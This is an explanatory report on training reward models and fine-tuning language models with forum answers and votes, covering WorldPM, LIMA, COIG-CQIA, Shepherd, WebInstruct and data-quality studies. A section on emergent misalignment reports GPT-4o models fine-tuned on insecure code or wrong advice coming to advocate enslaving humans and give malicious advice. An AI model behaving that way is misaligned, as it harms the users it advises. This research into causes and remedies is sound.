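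Wang and colleagues attribute the subjective results mainly to style. People who compare chatbots often prefer long answers with headings and lists, and WorldPM relied less on these features as it trained, so the researchers adjusted the scores for length and formatting. After this adjustment, the largest model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on the human choices, but more training data still didn't help, which they call an open question. Style is an especially poor explanation for the results on HelpSteer2, a set of answers rated by trained annotators, because those results didn't improve with scale and adjusting for style barely changed them.

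Some of the test labels are also wrong. One question from the chatbot site asks whether a + c must divide b + d when a divides b and c divides d. The visitor preferred a reply with a false proof that it must. WorldPM scored that reply −1.84 and gave 0.76 to the other reply, which had a valid counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13). On the test, this counts as a mistake by WorldPM. The researchers chose the example to support their argument, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

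### How the model learned to rely on length

WorldPM also tests Askell and colleagues' guess about trivial features. Wang and colleagues split held-out Stack Exchange pairs into those where voters preferred the longer answer and those where they preferred the shorter one. Early in training, the model predicted 82% of the first group correctly but only 57% of the second, so it was choosing the longer answer too often.

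To see by how much, suppose that voters prefer the longer answer in 52.9% of pairs, the figure that Spangher and colleagues found for Mathematics Stack Exchange. The model picks the longer answer in 82% of those pairs and in 43% of the rest:

0.529 × 0.82 + 0.471 × 0.43 ≈ 0.64.

The model would choose the longer answer 64% of the time, although the voters did so only 53% of the time.

Wang and colleagues describe this as over-reliance on style, but a model can choose longer answers more often than voters do even if it estimates the effect of length correctly. If longer answers win 53% of the time and length is the only information the model has, it is most accurate when it always picks the longer answer. The same would happen in best-of-N sampling.

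A model can come to rely less on length by learning more about the content of the answers. During training, accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was preferred rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pairs seen, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed about the same. The link between the model's choices and length also weakened with more data and larger models, but it remained stronger than the link between the votes and length.

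Scale therefore reduces how much the model exaggerates voters' preference for length, but there is no reason to expect it to remove the preference itself. If people upvote an answer partly because it is longer, a model that predicted their votes perfectly would also favour longer answers.

The change in length preference also affected the reward model's apparent quality. Wang and colleagues used WorldPM to choose the best of 256 answers to each test prompt, and the chosen answers became shorter as training went on. On Arena Hard, where the AI judge's instructions mention conciseness, the 72-billion-parameter model's results improved until about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, where the judge is asked only to pick the best output from a human perspective, they peaked at 600,000 pairs.

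### What fine-tuning adds

Qwen recommends fine-tuning WorldPM before use. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on three datasets of very different sizes and compared each resulting model with one fine-tuned on the same data without WorldPM. The table gives the average change in accuracy for the 72-billion-parameter model, in percentage points, after adjusting for style.

| Kind of test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
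|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (8 tests) | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Adversarial (3 tests) | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Subjective (3 tests) | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Safety (4 tests) | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

These averages are smaller than the headline gains in the paper, partly because the paper reports relative changes. For example, it lists a rise from 70.5 to 78.8 on a programming test as 11.7%, although the difference is 8.3 percentage points.

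As in 2021, pre-training on votes helped most when there was little other data. With 800,000 fine-tuning pairs, it made little difference on average. WorldPM was around 90% accurate on two of the adversarial tests before any fine-tuning, so the later training may have removed some of what it had learned.

Longer pre-training generally improved the fine-tuned model, most consistently on the objective tests, but much of the gain came from the first five million pairs. The largest model's training loss fell suddenly after about 12.6 million pairs, which the researchers call a "moment of epiphany". They think the model had found a more general way to represent preferences. It is hard to give this event much weight when much of the gain came before it. It also happened in a single run, and the researchers did not rule out other causes, such as a change in the data at that point.

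The Qwen team also used WorldPM in reinforcement learning. They trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models, one of them starting from WorldPM, on in-house preference data and used each to train the language model QwQ-32B. On the team's own tests, starting from WorldPM raised the score from 56.6 to 64.5 for code, from 73.5 to 78.1 for creative writing and from 60.1 to 62.4 for mathematics. The gains on three public tests were smaller, between 0.1 and 2.1 points. An AI judge produced these scores, so they could partly reflect its biases.

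### Are the votes necessary?

All of these comparisons are between WorldPM and a model with no preference pre-training. The 15 million pairs contain about 30 billion tokens of text, and some of the gain could come from exposure to that text or from practice at comparing answers. Training on the same pairs with randomly shuffled labels would show how much of the gain depends on the votes, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a test. There doesn't seem to be an independent replication of WorldPM's scaling results.

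Reward models can also be pre-trained without votes or other labels. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used text from web pages about mathematics. They split each passage into a beginning and a continuation, then trained the reward model to score the true continuation above continuations from other passages. After only 11 million tokens of training, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, had risen by up to 7.7 percentage points.

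The result depended heavily on how similar the continuations were. When Fan and colleagues split the text only between sentences, the gain was only 0.8 points. They think this is because their sentence-splitting procedure discarded many passages, so the remaining ones tended to come from unrelated pages, which made the wrong continuations easy to reject. Forum pairs avoid this problem because both answers respond to the same question.

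Their best model scored 73.8 on the original RewardBench, compared with 84.4 for Wang and colleagues' model of the same size, which was trained on 800,000 Stack Exchange pairs. But at WorldPM's average of 2,000 tokens per pair, the Stack Exchange model was trained on about 145 times as much text. A fair comparison would use the same starting model and the same amount of text for both methods.

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) pre-trained their reward model, POLAR, on machine-written answers instead. POLAR learns to tell whether two answers came from the same language model. After fine-tuning on human rankings, it scores a new answer by how closely it resembles a reference answer. The 7-billion-parameter version beat WorldPM-72B by an average of 5.8 percentage points at predicting preferences. That is impressive for a model a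 tenth of the size, but POLAR has a reference answer to compare with, while WorldPM scores an answer from the question and answer alone.

### Does the vote margin matter?

Developers who want to keep all the votes must decide how to handle pairs of answers with nearly equal scores. Wang and colleagues sorted Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in votes and trained a separate model on each group. They conclude that the size of the difference does not affect performance.

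| Difference in votes | PPE-Human | PPE-Objective | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.1 | 59.4 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 70.3 |
| 3–5 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 71.3 |
| 6–10 | 62.3 | 59.3 | 76.1 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| 11 or more | 62.5 | 60.5 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

The averages differ by only one point, which supports the researchers, but the results on the separate tests don't. On RewardBench, training on the pairs with the smallest margins gave scores 4.3 to 5.6 points lower than training on the other groups. That difference is more than half the gap between Stack Exchange and Reddit on the same test, a gap the researchers treat as a sign of better data. On RM-Bench, the smallest margins gave the best scores, and scores fell with each wider group. Without repeated training runs, it is impossible to tell how much of this is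 chance, but the steady fall on RM-Bench doesn't look like chance.

The results may be mixed partly because a wider vote margin removes near-ties but can strengthen the bias toward early answers, as on Mathematics Stack Exchange. Which effect matters more could depend on the test.

Stanford suggests training only on SHP pairs in which one score is at least twice the other. This rule uses the ratio of the scores, while Wang and colleagues grouped pairs by the difference, so their results conflict with it less than they appear to. For example, scores of 2 and 1 fall in their lowest group but pass Stanford's rule, while scores of 300 and 280 fall in their highest group but fail it. Since many Stack Exchange answers have only a few votes, the lowest group probably contains many pairs that Stanford's rule would keep.

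The two teams also measured success differently. The Stanford team tested its models on held-out Reddit votes, where a model can gain accuracy by learning the voters' biases. Wang and colleagues used outside benchmarks, where predicting which Stack Exchange answer got more votes doesn't raise a model's score. Training on pairs with wide vote margins could therefore improve accuracy on held-out votes without making the model better at judging a chatbot's answers.

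Outside benchmarks also have biases. Wang and colleagues found that in one part of a programming test, the correct answer was usually the shorter one, with a correlation of −0.62 between correctness and length. They removed that part because a model could do well on it just by preferring shorter answers.

Wang and colleagues' table also can't show whether wider margins help a reward model learn how much better one answer is, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Preference strength can be useful when it is measured well. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses agreement between annotators as the measure and reports a gain of 3.0 percentage points on RewardBench 2 over ordinary Bradley–Terry training. A vote margin is a poorer measure because it also grows with the number of people who see the question.

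Even a reliable gain in a judge's accuracy may not produce a better language model. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on votes for Reddit stories, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes. They used its choices as the standard for training and testing smaller judges. Small judges that reasoned before choosing agreed with the large judge more often than those that answered immediately. But when the small judges were used to train language models to write stories, the judges that answered immediately produced the higher peak rating in seven of eight comparisons.

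The reasoning judges were also trained by a different method, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause. The ratings came from the large judge, so they reflect Reddit voters' preferences as that judge had learned them. Still, language models trained with the more accurate judge usually did worse. Neither Stanford's advice nor Wang and colleagues' table rests on a test in which reward models trained on wide and narrow margins are each used to train a language model and people compare the answers.

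## Fine-tuning on forum answers, good and bad

A reward model can learn from a wrong answer that is ranked last, but supervised fine-tuning teaches a language model to imitate every answer it is given, including the wrong ones. The harm depends on how many answers are wrong and whether their mistakes follow a common pattern.

### Why imitation copies mistakes

Cross-entropy training raises the probability of every token in the training answer, right or wrong. In the earlier Python example, the model gave `dict` a probability of 0.6 and `set` 0.2. Training on answer A, which is wrong, raises the score for `set` with a gradient of size 0.8 (one minus its probability) and lowers the score for `dict` with a gradient of size 0.6. Training on answer B, which is right, would raise the score for `dict` with a gradient of size 0.4. The gradient toward the wrong answer is twice as large because the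 model gave that answer a lower probability. DPO could correct this with the label "B over A", which lowers the probability of A, but fine-tuning has no rejected answer whose probability it can lower.

Most tokens in a wrong answer are harmless. In `list(set(items))`, only `set` is a mistake, but the loss treats it like any other token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual loss, which covers only the answer's tokens, so the model doesn't learn to imitate badly written questions.

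More data helps only if most of the answers are right. Suppose that 40% of the answers to questions like this one continue with `set`, which is wrong, and 60% with `dict`, which is right. The loss is lowest when the model gives the two tokens those probabilities. A model that samples its output will then make the mistake 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most probable token will never make it. If 60% of the answers were wrong, the model that picks the most probable token would always make the mistake. In Chen and colleagues' audit, 70% of the answers about secure connections were insecure.

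Errors also do more harm when the model already makes them. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on vision-language models that train on examples they generate themselves, distinguishes errors unrelated to the input from errors that match the model's own. A model can tolerate many errors of the first kind, but further training reinforces the second. Forum errors may well be of the second kind, since language models have usually been trained on a lot of forum text before fine-tuning.

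Sloppy writing in fine-tuning data seems to do much less harm than wrong content. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), corrupting 40% of the labels lowered performance by 21% on average, far more than grammatical errors did. Typos slightly improved accuracy in most cases.

### LIMA's rules for Stack Exchange

The best-known test of filtering on real forum answers comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a version of Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples, 400 of them from Stack Exchange. They chose those 400 as follows:

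- They sampled 200 questions from 75 science and technology sites and 200 from 99 other sites, and evened out the differences in size so that the largest sites didn't dominate.
- Within each site, they took the questions with the highest scores that made sense from the title alone.
- They used the top answer if its vote score was at least 10.
- They dropped answers shorter than 1,200 or longer than 4,096 characters, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers.
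- They removed links, images and most formatting, but kept code blocks and lists.

Of the rules for answers, only the vote score relates to whether an answer is right. The others make the text look like a helpful assistant's output. All three answers in the Python thread would probably fail for being too short.

Zhou and colleagues trusted Reddit's votes less, because witty or sarcastic comments often get more votes than serious ones. They picked 150 pieces of creative writing by hand and took only test questions from r/AskReddit because its top answers were unreliable.

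To test the filter, they fine-tuned one 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 answers chosen without any quality or style rules. Each model answered every test question five times, and ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. The model trained on filtered answers scored 0.5 points higher on average, a statistically significant difference.

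It is hard to say how much of this half point came from the votes, because the filter also removed every short answer. A model trained on longer answers will write longer ones, which an AI judge may rate as more helpful. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. A third model, trained on answers that passed the style rules regardless of their vote score, would have helped separate the effect of the votes from that of the style rules.

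Increasing the number of filtered answers up to 16-fold brought no further improvement. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style and format. If that is right, a few wrong facts among the fine-tuning examples should do little damage.

They also found that as training continued, the 65-billion-parameter model became worse at predicting held-out Stack Exchange answers, while ChatGPT gave the model's own answers higher grades. A developer who stops training when the model best predicts forum text may therefore stop too early.

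### A joke forum that beat Zhihu

*COIG-CQIA* (Liang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) relied much less on votes. Its 45,173 Chinese examples came from 18 sources, including Zhihu, a general question site where no one reviews answers before they appear. The team started with 10 million Zhihu entries and kept the 2 million answers with more than 50 upvotes. A keyword filter for sensitive or harmful content reduced these to 100,000. GPT-4 then graded the answers from 1 to 10, and about 8,000 scored above 8. Human reviewers kept the best 5,600, or about 0.3% of the answers that had passed the vote threshold.

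Answers from SegmentFault, a Chinese site similar to Stack Overflow, were limited to accepted ones with at least five upvotes, from posts made after 2018, because older posts might be out of date. Reviewers then read every remaining answer. In a final check of 100 examples from the whole dataset, people judged 98% to be correct and acceptable.

Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each source separately, and GPT-4o graded the results on a range of everyday tasks. The table shows average scores out of 100 for some of the sources, along with the number of examples listed for each in the full dataset.

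| Training data | Examples | Qwen2-7B | LLaMA-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 53.7 | 6.9 |
| Ruozhiba, a joke forum | 240 | 83.5 | 42.7 |
| Zhihu | 8,837 | 63.7 | 26.5 |
| SegmentFault | 458 | 58.6 | 24.3 |
| Douban, reviews of books and films | 3,132 | 47.0 | 22.2 |
| Xiaohongshu, lifestyle posts | 1,508 | 36.9 | 16.3 |
| wikiHow, how-to articles | 1,876 | 30.2 | 18.6 |
| All sources | 45,173 | 68.7 | 41.9 |

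Surprisingly, fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on just 240 examples from Ruozhiba, a forum known for puns and trick questions, gave a score almost 15 points higher than fine-tuning on the full dataset, and 20 points higher than fine-tuning on Zhihu. Liang and colleagues suggest that the forum's logical traps improve a model's reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the forum's users didn't write the answers. Liang and colleagues took only the titles of popular threads. People identified the trick in each title, and GPT-4 generated replies until one was correct. The comparison is therefore mostly between human answers and checked GPT-4 answers, judged by a closely related model, GPT-4o. To find out whether the jokes helped, Liang and colleagues would have needed GPT-4 answers to ordinary Zhihu questions, produced with the same care.

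Real forum answers had mixed effects. Training on Zhihu raised Qwen2-7B's mathematics score from 46.2 to 77.6 but lowered its score on questions with a fixed answer from 58.7 to 36.1. Training on SegmentFault, a programming site, changed the model's coding score little, from 67.1 to 65.7. Three of the eleven single sources lowered Qwen2-7B's average score, although Liang and colleagues write that all the fine-tuned models improved significantly.

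Wrong answers alone can't explain the poor result for wikiHow. Zhou and colleagues considered its articles almost uniformly good, but they too found that training on 2,000 of them produced a worse model than training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers. Both teams point to the lack of variety in wikiHow's questions, which all begin with "how to".

### Using votes to find criticism

Forums also contain objections to wrong answers, usually in the comments underneath. In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) used these comments to train a 7-billion-parameter model to criticize other models' answers. They took questions, answers and replies from Stack Exchange and 16 subreddits, then looked for replies that contained words such as "wrong" or "agree", or that came before the author edited the answer.

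Since commenters can also be wrong, they added rules based on votes. If a commenter mostly agreed with the answer, the answer needed a score of at least 10 and the comment at least 2. If the commenter called the answer wrong, the comment needed a score above 2 and higher than the answer's. They kept only the highest-scoring comment from each post.

The second rule works well only when readers have noticed the mistake. In the Python thread, a comment saying that sets don't keep their order would need 41 votes to outscore answer A. With 15 votes, the correction would be well supported, but the rule would still discard it. A comment saying "exactly, that's right" would need only 2 votes to be kept, and the critic would then be trained to approve the wrong answer.

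There is a different problem in one of the published training examples, where an answer said that Microsoft did not plan to support rounded corners in Internet Explorer 8 and had announced nothing beyond that. The chosen comment calls this "obviously wrong" because version 9 was supposed to support them, but the answer may well have been accurate when its author posted it.

Human judges preferred Shepherd's criticism to ChatGPT's about half the time, which was impressive for a small model in 2023. They gave Shepherd more top marks than ChatGPT, but also found more cases where it misjudged whether an answer was right. The training data also included 1,317 expert critiques, and performance improved as the team added more of these to the forum comments. The team did not train a version without the vote rules, so the votes' effect is unknown.

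### Newer evidence on quality and quantity

Later studies only partly support the view, encouraged by LIMA, that a small, clean dataset beats a large, noisy one. In *STORM-BORN* (2025), LLaMA2-7B correctly answered 8.0% of school mathematics problems before fine-tuning, 8.8% after training on 100 carefully chosen examples, and 5.2% after training on the full, unfiltered dataset. All three scores are low, but training on the unfiltered data clearly made the model worse.

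*IKS-Instruct* (2026), a dataset about Indian knowledge systems, is a case where a smaller, cleaner dataset produced a worse model. When its developers expanded it from 13,882 to 20,000 pairs, mostly with error-prone automatic examples, the trained model's grade fell from 6.39 to 6.33. They then cut a later version down to 7,130 pairs that were better by several measures of data quality, and the grade fell further, to 6.12.

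A dataset can also suit one kind of training and not another. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes a Hausa model whose developers added a noisier tier of data at each stage of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the added data cut refusals of harmless requests from 40.5% to 24.5%. In DPO it hardly helped, because each extra pair contained two safe answers that differed only in quality. Forum answers could likewise be useful for supervised fine-tuning even if their rankings add little to DPO.

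People disagree partly because they mean different things by quality. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, sorted examples by several simple measures and trained separate models on the low-, middle- and high-scoring ones. The best predictor of a useful example was the share of its text that belonged to the answer rather than the question, which is unrelated to whether the answer is true.

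Even a true answer can be a poor training example. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that models answered factual questions best after only 240 examples, and that larger sets often lowered accuracy, in one case by almost 9%, when they consisted of facts the model could rarely recall before fine-tuning. This complicates using forums to teach a model about new software, because its earlier training didn't cover those answers.

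### What happens when every answer is wrong

Fine-tuning a model on deliberately wrong answers can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice, according to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

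*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) repeated the experiment with eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions on each subject, and for each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on either kind of wrong answer produced a broadly misaligned model, and the subtle errors had a slightly stronger effect.

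They then mixed right and wrong answers while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code, it appeared only at 75%. They had used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature, which they call the "toxic persona", that is active in text by morally questionable characters. This feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the answers were bad, although the model still passed every test of its behavior.

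The damage was easy to undo. Fine-tuning on fewer than 200 examples of secure code brought the model's misalignment score close to zero, and correct health advice worked almost as well.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) tested more proportions, also with GPT-4o and 6,000 examples. For each subject, an AI judge graded the trained model's answers to about 100 new questions. The table shows the number graded poor or dangerous after training on obviously wrong answers.

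| Share of wrong answers in training | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

When up to a quarter of the training answers were wrong, the models' bad output barely increased, but when three quarters were wrong, the damage was severe. This is roughly what one would expect from imitation. The models ran at a temperature of zero, always choosing the most probable token, so a mistake found in a minority of the training answers rarely shows up in the output.

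Ouyang and colleagues warn in their abstract that performance degrades "dramatically" when 10% to 25% of the training data is incorrect. Their evidence is that at 10% incorrect, the number of answers graded excellent fell from 89 to 16 in finance and from 78 to 9 in law. But they never trained a model on correct answers alone. Their "100% correct" baseline is GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so the fall may come from imitating plainer answers rather than from the errors. Two of the three researchers work at Invisible Technologies, a data company with an interest in the stronger claim.

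They also measured misalignment on unrelated questions. When 90% of the finance answers in the training data were obviously wrong, 22.5% of responses were malicious. That fell to 9.5% when 75% were wrong and to zero at 50%. Insecure code had no such effect at any proportion, whereas the OpenAI team saw mild misalignment when 75% of the code was insecure. The temperature setting may again partly explain the difference, because the OpenAI team sampled several responses to each question and could catch behavior that appears only occasionally.

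### Why honest mistakes seem less dangerous

The error rates found in forum audits may be less alarming than they seem beside experiments in which a model became misaligned when a quarter of the health answers were wrong. A single model wrote all the wrong answers in these experiments on instruction, so unlike forum mistakes, they share a pattern that training can pick up. Shifting the whole model toward a character who gives bad advice makes thousands of these answers more probable at once, which lowers the loss more easily than learning each mistake separately.

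When mistakes are scattered, a model can't fit the data well just by acting like a bad adviser. If 20 answers in 100 are wrong, doing so makes those 20 more probable but the other 80 less probable. The people who wrote the wrong answers were also trying to help, and they wrote in the same tone as those who got it right. The model fits the data better by learning the particular mistake, such as switching off certificate checks when a connection fails. This argument is not conclusive, since planted errors had some effect even as a small minority, but it is consistent with the evidence from real human errors.

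Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 5,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, with naturally occurring errors, and on 6,000 vulnerable functions from public code. Some of the models gave misaligned responses, but those models were also incoherent. Among models that remained coherent, fewer than 1% of responses were misaligned. The toxic persona feature, which was very active after training on planted errors, was not very active in these models.

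Good human answers also caused the incoherence, so mistakes don't seem to be the main cause. Training did less harm when GPT-4o first rewrote the human text with minimal changes. People write differently from the model, and training it to imitate them probably disrupts it. Developers therefore risk this harm even if they use only correct forum answers.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates the harmful features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. They conclude that either the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing matters. Forum data has the format but not the model's phrasing, and the OpenAI results suggest that the format alone is not enough to cause misalignment.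 However, the naturally occurring wrong human answers in those tests covered only mathematics and code, and bad human advice on health could have a different effect.

AI answers pasted into forums are an exception. They have both the format and the phrasing, and about half of the ChatGPT answers that Kabir and colleagues studied contained an error. Those errors were still unintended, and nobody seems to have tested whether they misalign a model. Either way, a model trained on flawed code such as `list(set(items))` will write it for users, even if its author meant well.

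### Weighting and labeling instead of deleting

Deleting doubtful answers also removes any useful content in them. One alternative is to multiply each answer's loss by a weight that depends on the answer's quality. In reward-weighted regression, the weight is exp(R/β), where R is a quality score and β controls how strongly R affects the weight.

Suppose an automatic test gives answer A a quality score of 0 and answers B and C a score of 1. With β = 0.5, B and C each get 7.4 times the weight of A, and A's share of the total weight falls from 33% to 6%. The weight never reaches zero, so training still makes A, the wrong answer, slightly more probable. Weights proportional to the vote scores would instead raise A's share from 33% to 63%.

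Weights can also apply to parts of an answer. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues for giving some tokens more influence than others. In principle, a developer could train on all of answer A except `set`, but someone would first have to identify `set` as the mistake.

Another method, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of each token in text marked as bad. A drawback is that it would also lower the probability of `list(`, which answer A shares with the correct answer B.

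Conditional training avoids the problem by labeling which text is good. The developer puts one marker before good text and another before bad text, then trains the model on all of it with the ordinary loss. When the model is in use, the system starts each answer with the marker for good text. The model has still learned what bad answers look like, but it has learned to write them after the other marker.

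Korbak, Shi and colleagues (*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, 2023) compared these methods on small models with 124 million parameters. They wanted the models to avoid toxic language, personal information and badly formatted Python code, and used automatic tools to score each sentence or line of the training text.

Conditional training gave the best balance between avoiding unwanted text and keeping general ability. It reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Deleting low-scoring documents ranked first or second at avoiding unwanted text, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on two of the three tasks. The two weighting methods brought little improvement and a clear loss of general ability. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxic language but helped only slightly on the other two tasks.

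Conditional training was also more effective when it started earlier. For personal information, the average score was 0.0013 when it ran from the start and 0.0018 when it covered only the second half of training. Pre-training data often already includes unlabeled forum answers, so labeling them only during fine-tuning would probably achieve less.

Correctness is also harder to detect than an insult or a badly placed space. Korbak and colleagues used the same tools to label the training text and to score the results, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when the labels are often wrong. For a rough estimate, suppose that 45% of answers are insecure, as in Chen and colleagues' audit, and that a checker correctly labels 90% of the secure answers and 90% of the insecure ones. About 8% of the answers with the good marker would then be insecure, and a model that imitated them perfectly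 would give insecure answers at the same rate. If the labels came from voters who ignored security, the share would still be 45%.

Deleting everything the checker rejects would leave the same 8%, but conditional training still lets the model learn from the rest, for example which libraries exist and how people describe their problems. A developer who trusts the checker enough could also have a model rewrite the rejected answers, which keeps the questions but may introduce new errors.

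## Rewriting and checking forum answers before training

Filtering discards good questions when their answers are bad. Many developers instead keep the question and have a language model repair the answer or write a new one. They do this mostly in mathematics, where many questions have a final answer that a program can check against a reference answer.

### One thread, step by step

Suppose a mathematics forum contains this thread:

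| Post | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | "Exams are over at last! How many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both?" |
| Reply 1 | "Is this from last year's regional?" |
| Reply 2 | "33 + 19 − 6 = 46" |
| Reply 3 | "Take the 6 out twice. 40." |

There are 33 multiples of 3 below 100 and 19 multiples of 5. Six numbers are in both lists and must be removed from each, which leaves 27 + 13 = 40. Reply 2 removed those six numbers only once.

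Pipelines differ in the details, but a typical one has five steps:

1. *Find the question.* A model reads the first post, drops the remark about exams and copies out the problem. If the post had only asked for book recommendations, the model would reject the thread.
2. *Extract the answer.* A model reads the replies, ignores the first and has to choose between 46 and 40. This step catches the mistake in reply 2 if the model understands that reply 3 corrects it.
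3. *Rewrite or regenerate.* Reply 3 is right but explains almost nothing. A model can expand it into a full solution, or it can solve the problem from scratch several times without seeing the replies.
4. *Check.* Suppose one new solution wrongly includes 100, counts 20 multiples of 5 and arrives at 41. Comparing this with the extracted answer, 40, exposes the slip.
5. *Discard.* The developer deletes that solution and keeps the ones that reach 40.

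A mistake in the second step can make the later steps favor a wrong answer. If the model extracts 46 instead of the correct answer, 40, rewriting produces a fluent explanation of the wrong answer. Regenerating doesn't help if the developer still trusts the extracted answer. If 14 of 16 new solutions reach 40 and two repeat the mistake in reply 2, the last step would delete the 14 correct solutions and keep the two wrong ones.

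A solution can also reach the right final answer through bad reasoning. Two fifths of all whole numbers meet the condition in the long run, so a solution that just takes two fifths of 100 would pass the check. The same shortcut gives 20 for numbers below 50, but the right answer is 19.

### WebInstruct

In *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built an early dataset of this kind, WebInstruct, from the web at large. They collected 18 million pages and had a language model look for questions with answers. It found them on only 30% of the pages, yielding about 5 million pairs. Two models then refined these pairs by removing clutter and adding missing explanations, which produced 10 million pairs in total. Forums supplied 13% of the dataset, and exam-style questions made up the rest.

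Training on WebInstruct raised the average score of Mistral-7B, a small general model, from 38.8 to 52.8 on seven reasoning tests. Yue and colleagues also report that, with 1 to 10 million examples, refined pairs gave consistently better results than extracted pairs on three tests, though they show this only in a graph. In a separate comparison, the forum pairs improved the model on all five tests, but less than the education pairs did on four of them.

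The refining models had to explain the answer they were given, whether or not it was right. One of the examples that Yue and colleagues list as good is a quiz question about which of four phrases is not biased language. The extracted answer is "I think I've been gypped", and the refined version adds an argument that this phrase doesn't target a particular group, although "gypped" comes from "Gypsy".

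People also compared 50 refined pairs with the extracted versions and found that refinement had improved 78% of them and introduced false content into 10%. Because the sample was so small, the true rate of new errors could be from about 3% to 22%. Refinement can also lose content. One user wanted a tool that draws Venn diagrams from a list of subset relations. The refined question left out most of the relations and the user's sketch, and the refined answer suggested updating the software.

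A later test was much less favorable. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) had GPT-4o judge 50,000 WebInstruct answers, and it accepted only about 56%, though the paper elsewhere puts the error rate above 50%. The earlier check counted false content that refinement had added, so mistakes already on the web page may explain part of the gap. Wang, Yue and Chen then fine-tuned three models on different versions of the data, and the table shows the models' average scores on six mathematics tests.

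| Training data, 50,000 examples | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| WebInstruct answers | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| WebInstruct answers that GPT-4o accepted | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| New answers by GPT-4o | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o's criticism of WebInstruct answers | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

Training on refined but unchecked answers made all three models worse. Two of the models had already been trained heavily on mathematics, and all three may already have been able to write better answers than the ones they were trained to imitate. Refining an answer helps only if the result is better than what the model would write anyway.

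GPT-4o's new answers were to the same questions as the unchecked set, so the difference between those two rows comes from the answers. The accepted answers were to different, probably easier questions. In the last row, the models learned to criticize a given answer instead of imitating it, much as Shepherd learned from forum comments. This worked best for all three models, so an answer that is bad to imitate can still be useful. However, the models also learned some of GPT-4o's knowledge of mathematics from the criticism.

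### Rewriting olympiad solutions

Art of Problem Solving (AoPS) is a forum where users discuss competition problems. In *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, Mahdavi, Li and colleagues (2025) started with 1,076,712 of its threads. A small model filtered out 56% of them because the first post contained no concrete mathematical question. A larger model extracted all the solutions from the remaining threads, and a third, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrote each solution as a list of steps. This produced 652,000 question-and-answer pairs, nearly all of which went into a training set called AoPS-Instruct.

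Users of the forum write for other experts and skip whatever seems obvious. One user had to find all natural numbers x and y for which 2^(2^x) + 1 = 17y. The user proved that x can't be more than 2 and then just stated the solution, x = 2 and y = 1. The rewritten version adds that x = 0 and x = 1 give 3 and 5, neither of which is a multiple of 17.

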